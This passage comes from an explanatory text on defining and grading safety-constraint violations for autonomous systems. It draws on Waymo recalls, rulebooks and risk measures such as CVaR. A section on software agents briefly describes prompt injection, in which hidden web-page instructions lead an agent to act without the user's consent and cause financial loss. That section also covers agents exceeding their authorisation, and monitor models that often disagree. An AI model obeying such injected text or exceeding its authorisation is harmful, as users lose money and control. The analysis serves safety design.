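Here $F$ is the permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If $m_R$ is 10 kg, the robot may move at up to 1.36 metres per second where it could hit a hand. For the chest, at 40 kg and 25 newtons per millimetre, the limit is 0.63 metres per second. The permitted force is the same for both, but the hand's limit is higher because a lighter body part is more easily pushed away by the robot.

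These limits are reliable only when the assumptions behind them hold. The volunteers were adults, so the data don't cover a robot in a nursery. A robot holding a screwdriver could stay within the force limit and still pierce the skin, so the specification also limits pressure.

### Writing the exceptions

Drivers sometimes have to break an ordinary rule, for instance to make room for an ambulance. Each exception to a rule needs its own measurable trigger, which can also fail.

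Waymo designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", a group that includes school buses. In effect, this was an exception to the rule that a car waits for a stopped school bus. Waymo described a failure of this feature in a recall report filed on 10 December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to the report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature already existed when a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The rule about buses had not changed, but the new predictions caused its exception to apply when the car should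 have kept waiting.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Schools kept their own counts over different periods. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and a count based only on citations would have left it out.

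By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated every affected car so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate) covering 2,895 vehicles. "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to its filing as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Reuters reported the same.

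The fix may still have reduced the violations. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before the query. Most of the incidents could fall in that longer period even if they had become less frequent. The filing omits the total, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The later incidents may also have other causes. On 12 January the car drove on because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, which the recall report does not mention as a cause. NHTSA has not yet said why the violations continued.

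In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over a different exception. A car has to recognise that a police officer directing traffic can overrule the signals at an intersection. The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An officer's order to stop holds until the officer changes it. If the software applies the order only while the officer is visible, the car could drive on when a passing van hides the officer. Waymo had completed an update by 6 November.

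### When two failures look alike

A second recall on the same day concerned cars driving into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had tried to fix a similar problem a few months before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, covers 3,871 vehicles. On two days in April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed the defect to cars giving too much priority to other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

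That "and/or" joins two different faults that look the same from the roadside. The car may fail to recognise the cones, which calls for better perception, or it may recognise them but rank another danger higher, which calls for different priorities. Waymo changed both perception and priorities, and also made its cars slow down whenever they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone.

The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers all 4,488 of its cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and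 in late November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

Separate counts make faults of this kind easier to trace. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend tracking the number of violations of each constraint alongside any overall total. For $K$ constraints and a run of $T$ steps, this gives the list

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{T}c_1(s_i,a_i),\;\dots,\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}c_K(s_i,a_i)\right).$$

Suppose a software update causes a fleet to block ten fewer buses a month and illegally pass ten more. The total number of violations would stay the same, but separate counts would show that one rule had begun to override the other.

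### Violations with and without injuries

A violation is a proxy for harm, so either can occur without the other. All four combinations of violation and harm, including the absence of both, occur in real cases, although two of them depend on which rules the designer has written.

| | Someone got hurt | Nobody got hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | A robotaxi failed to yield to a fire truck on an emergency call, and the crash injured a passenger | Waymo cars passed stopped school buses; Tesla cars rolled through stop signs |
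| **No violation** | A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, if investigators find that it broke no rule | Robotaxis held up San Francisco fire crews, if only crashes and traffic offences count |

The robotaxi that hit the fire truck, another of Koopman and Widen's examples, entered the intersection on a green light. It obeyed the signal but broke the rule about giving way to emergency vehicles. If its designers had written only the rule about signals, this crash would belong in the bottom row.

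In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A designer could write a rule that lowers the permitted speed when these are present at drop-off time. Under that rule, the car's 17 mph might be a violation, although it was below the posted limit. An injury without a violation is a reason to look for a rule like this, though reasonable rules can't prevent every injury.

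The school-bus record contains many violations and no injuries, but it is far too small to show that the rule is too strict. Even if one illegal pass in every thousand ended with a car hitting a child, there would be about a 97.5% chance of no collisions in the 25 violations that the schools in Austin and Atlanta documented. Counting violations is useful because they are common enough to reveal a hazard before it causes an injury. NHTSA reasoned similarly when it opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025. It had a report of one car driving around a bus near students who were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the regulator judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

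### Safety as a set of constraints

Companies often argue that their self-driving cars are safe by comparing their overall risk with that of human drivers. Waymo, for example, says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes. Koopman and Widen think a figure like that can't establish safety by itself. They propose that a system is acceptably safe when it meets all its *safety constraints*, the limits that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Keeping overall risk low would normally be one of several constraints, and a good result on it would not excuse violating another.

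This fits the constrained reinforcement learning problem quite closely, except that each constraint has its own cost function and limit, as in the version Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use. If a designer instead minimised net risk by adding the costs together, the agent could offset more of one violation with less of another.

Koopman and Widen test the idea on rolling stops. Suppose a study found that rolling through stop signs at clear intersections prevents rear-end collisions and makes the roads safer overall. They expect that people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine that breaks traffic law automatically, and that the company would be exposed to a negligence claim if the car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect. Their other main reason is that a vehicle designer can't analyse every effect a fleet has on a city, but can adopt a rule such as leaving the travel lanes when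 a fire truck with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the software estimates. They also suggest keeping robotaxis off a road where one has already got stuck. Under rules like these, many of the San Francisco incidents would count as violations that a car could detect. A lower total risk can also hide a higher risk for pedestrians, which is part of the question of how to combine risks.

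Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce a system's net benefits and possibly even its net safety. If the imaginary study were right, enforcing full stops would cause rear-end collisions, and some people would get hurt for the sake of a legal rule. Calling that result "safety" rather obscures the harm. But a company will seldom have a study that good, and it has an interest in believing that its shortcuts are harmless. When the evidence that breaking a rule has a net benefit is weak, enforcing the rule seems the better choice.

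Deciding who chooses the constraints is harder. Koopman and Widen say that stakeholders do, and that designers must identify the people whom losses might affect, but they don't say whose requirement prevails when stakeholders disagree. The school-bus case involved at least four stakeholders. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and the company said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted the cars off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until Waymo could ensure that they would obey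 the law. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply with the district's request.

These parties were applying different constraints. On 12 January, the Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the same bus, all breaking Texas law. If the constraint is to do no worse than other drivers, the Waymo car's conduct looks ordinary. NHTSA's practice is closer to Koopman and Widen's view than to Waymo's comparison. By their account, the regulator looks for a specific behaviour that it can associate with a pattern of losses, and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall record against that behaviour.

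Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a taxi is waiting behind a stopped school bus on a narrow road when an ambulance comes up behind it. If the taxi must never pass the bus and never hold up an ambulance, it cannot follow both rules. Formally, no policy satisfies every constraint, and a training procedure that raises the penalty for each violated constraint will keep raising penalties without finding a solution. The designer has to rank the constraints, write an exception or tolerate a certain number of violations.

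Koopman and Widen's definitions contain no rule for ranking constraints, and much of the trouble in Waymo's recalls came from incorrect ranking. The cars had reasons both to stay stopped for the bus and to get out of its way, and both to keep out of the construction zone and to avoid other hazards. The software put these reasons in the wrong order. A list of constraints alone would not have revealed the mistake. Anyone writing such a definition should therefore include the order of priority, so that a school district or a regulator can object to it before the cars are on the road.

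### Violations by software agents

Designers of an agent that works through files, websites and payment systems can count an action as a violation if it exceeds what someone authorised or causes a loss. Force and distance don't help define violations here, because the agent doesn't strike anything.

In *AgentDoG* (2026), researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory describe a set of models that monitor other agents. The researchers classify each unsafe run by where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm followed. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions, the agent might act on them without asking the user, and the user might lose money. Many earlier schemes put "prompt injection" (smuggling instructions into text that the agent reads) and "unauthorized access" in one list. The researchers object that the first is a source of risk while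 the second is a result, so a single incident can fall under both.

One category of agent error is exceeding authorisation, which covers acting without enough confirmation or explicit consent, especially when an agent modifies files, spends money or opens sensitive resources. The ten kinds of harm include loss of privacy, financial loss, damage to a system's security, injury to health and disruption of public services. A run counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, even when the final answer looks harmless.

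Designers might authorise the agent that clears out a company's shared drive to delete files only from an archive folder, unless a file's owner agrees to more. The measurable quantity is then the location of each deleted file, and the threshold is zero deletions outside the folder without the owner's agreement. Under this rule, deleting a file elsewhere without agreement is a violation even if a copy exists and nobody loses anything, while an employee can lose a file she still needed from the archive folder without any violation. Software can check locations against a list instantly and consistently, but the check is only as good as the list. A loss matters more to the employee, but she may not notice it for months, and measuring it requires a baseline.

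Judgements of whether a whole run was unsafe are much less consistent. The researchers had four language models from different companies label each of 500 artificially generated runs, averaging about nine turns each, as safe or unsafe. All four agreed on 273 runs and disagreed on the other 227 (45%). Two human experts then independently reviewed each disputed run, looking for observable evidence of unsafe behaviour rather than intent alone, and a third settled the cases where they differed. Newer models are now available and might agree more often. But with this much disagreement, a designer who let one such model decide what counts as a violation would get a definition that depended heavily on the choice of model.

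The tenth kind of harm, "functional and opportunity harm", includes inaction, poor performance and missed opportunities. The experts excluded cases in which an agent merely lacked the ability to do the task, but a designer who copied the category into a cost function would still penalize the agent for failing at its job, which the reward already does. An agent that declined a doubtful purchase could then be penalized for missing a bargain, which would push it to buy even though the cost was meant to make it careful.

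## Choosing between a pass-or-fail limit and a graded measure

If every violation costs 1, a delivery robot that brushes someone's sleeve does as badly as one that breaks someone's hip. Mathematicians call a cost of this kind an *indicator*, because it indicates only whether something happened. A *graded cost* also depends on how far the agent went over the line, or on how much damage it did. If $g$ is again the measured quantity and $\tau$ its threshold, the simplest graded cost is

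$$c_{\text{graded}}=w\,\max(0,\;g-\tau),$$

where $w$ is the cost of each unit of excess. With a speed limit of 1 metre per second and $w=1$, a robot moving at 1.1 metres per second has an indicator cost of 1 and a graded cost of 0.1. At 2 metres per second both costs are 1.

### How designers use the two kinds of cost

The *CRAX* benchmark uses both. Tomilin and colleagues build its costs from five types of constraint.

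| Constraint | What the agent must not do | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hit a solid obstacle or enter a hazard zone | Indicator for obstacles and square zones; graded by depth for round zones |
| Velocity | Exceed a speed limit | Indicator by default; a graded version is available |
| Height | Rise above a low ceiling | Graded |
| Contact | Touch the floor with a restricted foot | Indicator |
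| Boundary | Leave the permitted area | Indicator |

The shape of a graded cost determines how many shallow steps into a hazard the agent can trade for one deep step. In the navigation tasks, the cost of a round hazard zone rises linearly from zero at the edge to its full value at the centre. In another task, where a walking robot has to place its feet between hazards, the cost rises with the square of the depth. Stepping halfway into a hazard then incurs a quarter of the full cost, so four such steps add up to the same cost as one at the centre, compared with two if the cost were linear.

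The shape of the cost function also affects how many unsafe steps an agent can take within its budget. To stay below the *CRAX* limit of 25 per episode, an agent can take 24 unsafe steps if each costs 1, or 49 steps at half the maximum depth if the cost rises linearly with depth to 1.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use a graded cost that looks ahead. Their car has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. They first define a margin that is negative while the car is stable and clear of the obstacle, and positive once it overlaps the obstacle or becomes unstable. They then train a network to estimate $V$, the worst value the margin would reach during the manoeuvre if the car steered as well as possible against disturbances. The cost is

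$$c=\min\!\big(1,\ \max(0,\ V/\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the cost rises. A car that can still get through safely has a cost of 0. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, a car with $V=0.05$ would have a cost of 0.25, and any car with $V$ at or above 0.2 would have a cost of 1.

Jiang and colleagues argue that this cost lets the program distinguish slight violations from severe ones, which an indicator would not. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because all three methods they compared used a continuous cost. Their results do support looking ahead. When they replaced $V$ with the car's current margin, the share of runs in which the car got past the obstacle and back on course fell from 100% to 70%, though no car collided in either version. The cost is also the same for all violations once $V$ reaches $\epsilon$. $V$ measures overlap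 and instability, which are only loosely related to how badly anyone would be hurt.

### A score for how well a run keeps a rule

Many safety rules concern a whole run, such as "stay at least half a metre from people throughout, and reach the patient's door within ten minutes". Engineers write such rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. Each rule comes with a *robustness score* $\rho$, which gives the amount by which a run keeps or breaks it. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out how to build the score from simple conditions of the form $h(x)\ge 0$:

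$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(h\ge 0) &= h(x_t)\\
\rho(\text{not }\varphi) &= -\rho(\varphi)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\text{ and }\varphi_2) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)\big)\\
\rho(\text{always }\varphi) &= \text{the smallest }\rho(\varphi)\text{ over the period}\\
\rho(\text{eventually }\varphi) &= \text{the largest }\rho(\varphi)\text{ over the period}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the robot's closest approach to anyone is 0.7 metres. The first half of the rule requires the distance minus 0.5 to be at least 0. The lowest value this reaches is 0.2, so the first half scores 0.2. If "reaching the door" means coming within 1 metre of it, and the robot gets to 0.4 metres in time, the second half scores 0.6. The whole rule scores 0.2, the smaller of the two. If the robot had passed someone at 0.4 metres, the whole rule would have scored −0.1.

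*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a run with a positive score kept the rule and a run with a negative score broke it. The score therefore gives both the pass-or-fail verdict and a margin, which is useful when sensors are imprecise. According to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), the verdict cannot change unless the measurements shift by at least the size of the score. If the robot's sensors are accurate to 0.1 metres, a run that scores 0.2 kept the rule whatever the errors were, while a run that scores 0.05 may have broken it.

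But the score reflects only the worst moment. A robot that passes one visitor at 0.4 metres for a second scores the same as one that follows patients around at 0.4 metres all afternoon. The score also depends on the units, because the "min" compares numbers directly. If one condition is in metres and another in seconds, converting the distances to centimetres can change which condition sets the score. The designer has to scale the conditions so that equal numbers are roughly equally serious.

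Training an agent on the score is also awkward because the score depends on the whole run. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that partway through a run, a program can only calculate a range for the final score. Jagabathula and colleagues avoid this problem by turning the rule into a *tube*, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the rule. For a round tube, the reward at each moment is proportional to the tube's radius minus the agent's distance from its centre, so it is positive inside the tube and negative outside. This reward depends only on the agent's current position and the time, so the agent can learn from it without any memory of the run.

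The reward is graded, but the guarantee still depends on a pass-or-fail condition: the agent must stay in the tube at every moment. An agent that maximises total reward could leave the tube briefly if that let it spend longer near the centre afterwards. Designers who train on such a reward therefore still have to check that the finished policy stays in the tube at every moment of its runs.

### Three policies for a hospital robot

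An invented example shows how much the choice of cost can matter. A hospital is comparing three policies for a delivery robot, which touches at most one person per run. The weighted cost in the last row counts a light brush as 1, a bruising knock as 10 and a fracture as 1,000.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light brushes per 1,000 runs | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Bruising knocks per 1,000 runs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
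| Fractures per 1,000 runs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass-or-fail cost per run | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Severity-weighted cost per run | 0.040 | 0.025 | 1.000 |

C looks safest under the pass-or-fail cost, and an agent trained to minimise that cost would prefer it, but C is worst by a wide margin under the weighted cost. This result doesn't depend on precise weights. B's contacts are equivalent to 25 brushes (5 plus 2 × 10), so C scores better than B only if a fracture counts for less than 25 brushes, which few people would accept.

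The comparison between A and B is much closer. B has the lower cost only if a knock counts for less than 17.5 brushes. A designer who set a knock at 20 instead of 10 would choose A, and nothing in the table says which number is right. Grading reveals the problem with C, but the weights then carry the judgement between A and B. (Designers can estimate such weights from people's comparisons.)

Keeping a separate indicator for each kind of contact avoids some of this. A limit of zero fractures excludes C without any weights, but it leaves the choice between A and B open.

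Grading by severity also works only if the severe harm shows up in the data. If C causes one fracture per 1,000 runs on average, a trial of 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of containing none. C would then score zero on both costs and appear harmless. A cost based on something observed more often, such as the robot's speed near people, could give an earlier warning.

### The case for pass-or-fail limits

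A pass-or-fail limit can be easier to verify than a graded measure. An engineer with a good model of how a drone moves may be able to prove that it never rises above 3 metres. To show that expected severity is below 0.025 per run, the engineer would also need to know how often people get in the way and how badly each collision would hurt them.

Many legal duties and some rights are also pass-or-fail. A driver who passes a stopped school bus has broken Texas law whether the car was going 5 mph or 30, though a court may consider the speed afterwards. If a patient has refused to let the robot into her room, ten seconds inside is a violation, and quicker deliveries to other patients don't make up for it. With a graded penalty, the agent would enter whenever the reward was larger than the penalty.

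An indicator prevents this kind of trading only if the limit is zero in every run. Under an average budget, the agent can still exchange violations for reward until the budget runs out, as the taxi did when it drove aggressively one day in four. (Whether a limit should hold on average, with high probability or always is a separate choice.)

Sometimes the operator wants to trade violations of a limit against reward. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes *budgeted* decision processes, in which the agent learns a policy for every level of the limit. The operator can then see how much reward each level brings, and may allow small violations in return for a large improvement. This suits a limit on wear in a robot's joints, where the operator pays for the damage and gets the benefit, but it is a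 poor fit for the patient's refusal, because the hospital would be trading away something that belongs to her.

### The case for graded measures

A pass-or-fail limit gives no guidance once every option breaks it. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy build their method around this problem. They treat no outcome as impossible or forbidden, because a car may have only bad options and must still pick the least bad one.

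They start with a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the cost is 1 for any trip on which the car exceeds the limit, a car that has sped once has no reason to slow down for the rest of the trip. If the cost is the time spent above the limit, the car has a reason to slow down again, but none to prefer 50 km/h to 90 km/h. Their third version multiplies this time by the largest excess. Ten seconds above the limit with a top speed of 50 km/h then has a cost of 10 × 5 = 50, the same as two seconds with a top speed of 70 km/h. People may disagree that these are equally bad, but they can point to the formula and propose another.

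Censi and colleagues suggest measuring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so if a collision is unavoidable, halving the car's speed before impact cuts the energy transferred by about three quarters. A pass-or-fail indicator would be 1 at either speed, so a car trained on it alone would gain nothing by braking once a collision was unavoidable.

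Whether graded costs make learning easier, as supporters also say, depends on where the grading starts. The graded costs in *CRAX* are zero until the agent crosses the limit, so an agent that has never crossed it learns no more from them than from an indicator. After a crossing, they help by showing which direction leads back. A robustness score or a prediction such as $V$ changes before the violation happens, so it can warn the agent in time. But if a designer turns the prediction into a cost that is zero for all safe states, as Jiang and colleagues do, the cost no longer shows how close a safe car is to becoming unsafe.

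### What agents did when a violation only cost them points

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on two simulated machines, each given a path designed to break a safety limit. The path for a wheeled vehicle wove 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre, although the limit was 1.8 metres. The path for a drone was a loop that rose to 3.5 metres, although the ceiling was 3 metres. An agent earned more reward the more closely its machine followed the path, and it lost a fixed number of points, either 1 or 1,000, for each step that ended outside the limits, however far outside it was.

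The researchers trained ten agents at each weight and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if no step broke a limit. The last column shows results for their own method, which has a built-in guarantee.

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1,000 | Built-in guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: safe episodes | 1.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle: sideways distance from path | 0.53 m | 1.11 m | 0.53 m |
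| Drone: safe episodes | 47.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Drone: distance from path | 1.00 m | 1.14 m | 0.59 m |

The reward formula helps explain why a penalty of 1 had so little effect on the vehicle. Where the path is 2.5 metres out, a vehicle that stays at the 1.8-metre limit is 0.7 metres off the path and loses 50 × (0.7/1.8)² ≈ 7.6 points per step. The penalty for crossing the line is only 1 point per step, so the agent scores higher by leaving the lane.

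With a penalty of 1,000, the vehicle stayed in its lane but followed the path about half as well. A vehicle that keeps to the limit must be at least 0.35 metres off the path on average (measured, like the figures in the table, as a root mean square). The built-in guarantee achieved 0.53 metres with no violations, so the heavy penalty added more than half a metre of error without making the vehicle any safer.

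With the heavy penalty, the drone still exceeded the ceiling in about ten of its 10,000 episodes, by at most 4 millimetres. With a penalty of 1, the largest violation was 62 centimetres. A pass-or-fail count treats a 4-millimetre violation the same as flying into the ceiling at full speed, and only the graded figure shows that the smaller violation may not matter.

The experiment supports the idea that a penalty is hard to guess in advance, especially as Yun and colleagues had tuned the reward for following the path and had not considered safety. It doesn't show that every fixed penalty fails, since they tried only two weights and a value between them might have worked well. It also can't show whether a graded penalty would have done better, because they used an indicator at both weights.

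Adjustable penalties did worse here than the heavy fixed one. With a limit of zero, one adjustable method kept only 30.0% of the vehicle's episodes and 58.6% of the drone's free of violations. On *CRAX*, an adjustable penalty had clearly beaten a fixed one. The different pass marks may partly explain this, since a policy can pass in *CRAX* with a couple of dozen unsafe steps per episode, whereas a single unsafe step made an episode unsafe in this experiment.

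### A line the agent can't cross, with grading inside it

The method with the built-in guarantee combines a pass-or-fail limit with a graded measure. The agent can't trade the safety limit off against anything else, but within that limit it optimises an ordinary graded reward.

1. The researchers start with a small region around the centre of the lane, in which a simple controller provably keeps the vehicle.
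2. They train a backup policy to steer the vehicle into this region from as many other positions as possible, without leaving the lane.
3. At each step, the program simulates the backup policy from the vehicle's present position. It permits only actions that keep this escape route open.
4. If the agent chooses any other action, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

The machine therefore always has a safe way back, and the agent can pursue reward using any of the permitted actions. The proof assumes an accurate model of how the machine moves and a starting position from which the backup policy works. Both machines were simulated, so the model was exact, but a model of a real drone in gusty wind would not be.

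The guarantee comes from the filter, not from what the agent has learned. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained drone, none of its episodes were safe. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in 2020, that an agent unaware of its constraints may come to rely lazily on the "watchdog" that enforces them. Adding the filter only after training also kept every episode safe, but the drone then followed its path 41–45% less accurately. Training with the filter gives better performance, but the resulting agent may be dangerous if the filter fails.

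A pass-or-fail limit has to concern something the machine controls. Tomilin and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, for which unpredictable pedestrians and limited sensors can make perfect safety unattainable, with nuclear reactors, whose control they say allows no margin for error. The contrast is a little too sharp, since a reactor's sensors can fail too, but it supports this rule. The hospital robot's designer can't guarantee that it will never touch anyone, because a visitor may walk into it, but can guarantee that it never exceeds a certain speed near people, and can set that speed so that a collision is very unlikely to break a bone. Below that speed, a graded measure can weigh light brushes against harder knocks and late deliveries.

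### Putting the rules in order of priority

Another mixed design ranks the rules by priority and grades violations of each one separately. Censi and colleagues call such a ranking a *rulebook*. Each rule assigns every outcome a number for how badly it breaks that rule, with 0 for full compliance. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ breaks less badly. When the rules form a single ranked list, the comparison works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

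In one of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, so it can either hit the obstacle or swerve across a double line into an empty lane. It swerves because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. No reward for staying in lane, however large, could change that choice. If the rules were weighted penalties instead, a badly chosen weight might make the car hit the obstacle.

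They then put an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so that the car will hit something either way. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those someone else causes, so the car hits the obstacle in its own lane. That may well be the less harmful choice here, but under a strict ranking the car would also accept a deadly collision caused by someone else to avoid a scratch for which it would be at fault. This order protects the company from liability, while the people in the collision may care much more about the speed of the impact. Censi and colleagues say that priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public discussion, which would give those people a say.

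A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. In another example, the car can either pass close to an obstacle or cross a lane boundary to stay farther away, and the rulebook ranks neither option above the other. Censi and colleagues count this as an advantage, because regulators can set the priorities that matter to them and leave the rest to developers. The developers must then rank the remaining rules before the car can drive, and outsiders may never see what they chose. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) extends rulebooks with a ranking in which all rules are comparable, and scores violations of each rule from 0 to 1. That leaves fewer choices to the developers, but someone has to decide every comparison in advance.

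If the hospital robot's harms are ranked strictly, with fractures above knocks and knocks above brushes, A is the best option. C comes last because it causes a fracture. A beats B because B causes two knocks and A causes none, so the 40 brushes don't affect the result. By contrast, C was best under the pass-or-fail cost and B was best under the weighted cost.

The ranking needs no weights, but it is also extreme, because any difference in a more serious harm outweighs every difference in lesser ones. A would still rank above B if A brushed against someone on every run and B caused one knock in a million runs. Rulebooks let the designer avoid this by combining rules of equal rank into a single weighted score. If fractures stay at the top and knocks and brushes share a score below them, with weights of 10 and 1, B ranks first again.

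Strict ranking also becomes hard to use when outcomes are uncertain. The table shows no fractures for A or B in 1,000 runs, but any heavy robot that moves among people has some chance of causing one. If A's chance were one in ten million and B's were two in ten million, A would rank above B under a strict ranking, whatever else the two policies did. The designer can prevent this by treating all fracture risks below a stated level as equal, so that the choice between two policies below that level depends on the lower rules.

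## Combining how likely a harm is, how severe it is and who bears it

If brushing against someone has a severity of 1 and breaking someone's bone has a severity of 1,000, a hospital robot that brushes against someone on every run has the same expected severity as one that breaks someone's bone once in 1,000 runs. Both average 1 per run, but few patients would be indifferent between them.

This average is nonetheless the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), risk analysts adopted it from an influential 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and some of them accept no other meaning. The definition is convenient because a designer can add expected severities across hazards and set a limit on the total. But the total can stay within that limit even when a few runs go very badly.

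In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They found the same problem in trained agents when they ran policies from five standard constrained methods on simulated navigation tasks, for 100 episodes each. Most exceeded the budget even on average. One method had a mean cost of only 19 on one of the tasks, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

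### Looking at the worst runs

A *risk measure* is a rule for turning the whole range of possible costs into one number, such as the expected cost or the *worst case*. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that the worst case is often too cautious, since a car with the goal of never crashing would stay in the garage.

Two measures in between concern the worst share $q$ of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost at which that share begins. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost within it. For a random cost $Z$,

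$$\mathrm{VaR}_q(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le q\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\frac1q\int_0^q \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du .$$

The three hospital policies show how much the choice of measure matters. In 1,000 runs, A causes 40 brushes, B causes five brushes and two knocks, and C causes one fracture. As before, a brush has a severity of 1, a knock 10 and a fracture 1,000.

| Cost per run | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
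|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.040 | 0.025 | 1 |
| VaR, worst 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Worst case | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

Value at risk (VaR) is a poor measure here. C's cost is 0 on 99.9% of its runs, so its VaR at 1% is 0, which makes it look as good as B and better than A. Its VaR would still be 0 if C killed someone once in 1,000 runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps VaR as the target but trains the agent against an upper bound on it, calculated from the mean and variance of the cost. For C at 1%, this bound is about 315, so this kind of training would respond to the fracture.

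Conditional value at risk ranks C last at both the 5% and 1% levels, but A and B change places. In the worst 5%, or 50 of 1,000 runs, A has 40 brushes and averages 0.8, while B has five brushes and two knocks and averages 0.5. In the worst 1%, or ten runs, A has ten brushes and averages 1, while B has the same five brushes and two knocks and averages 2.5. A and B switch order at a tail of 2.5%.

A designer who chooses the size of the tail is therefore also choosing between many light contacts and a few harder ones. A hospital that makes 1,000 runs a day will see about ten from the worst 1% every day, which is a reason to look at a small tail. But small tails are hard to measure. With 100 test episodes, the worst 10% gives ten episodes to average and the worst 1% gives one. Small tails also make training harder. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that when a method learns from sampled tail episodes, the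 noise can grow in inverse proportion to the size of the tail.

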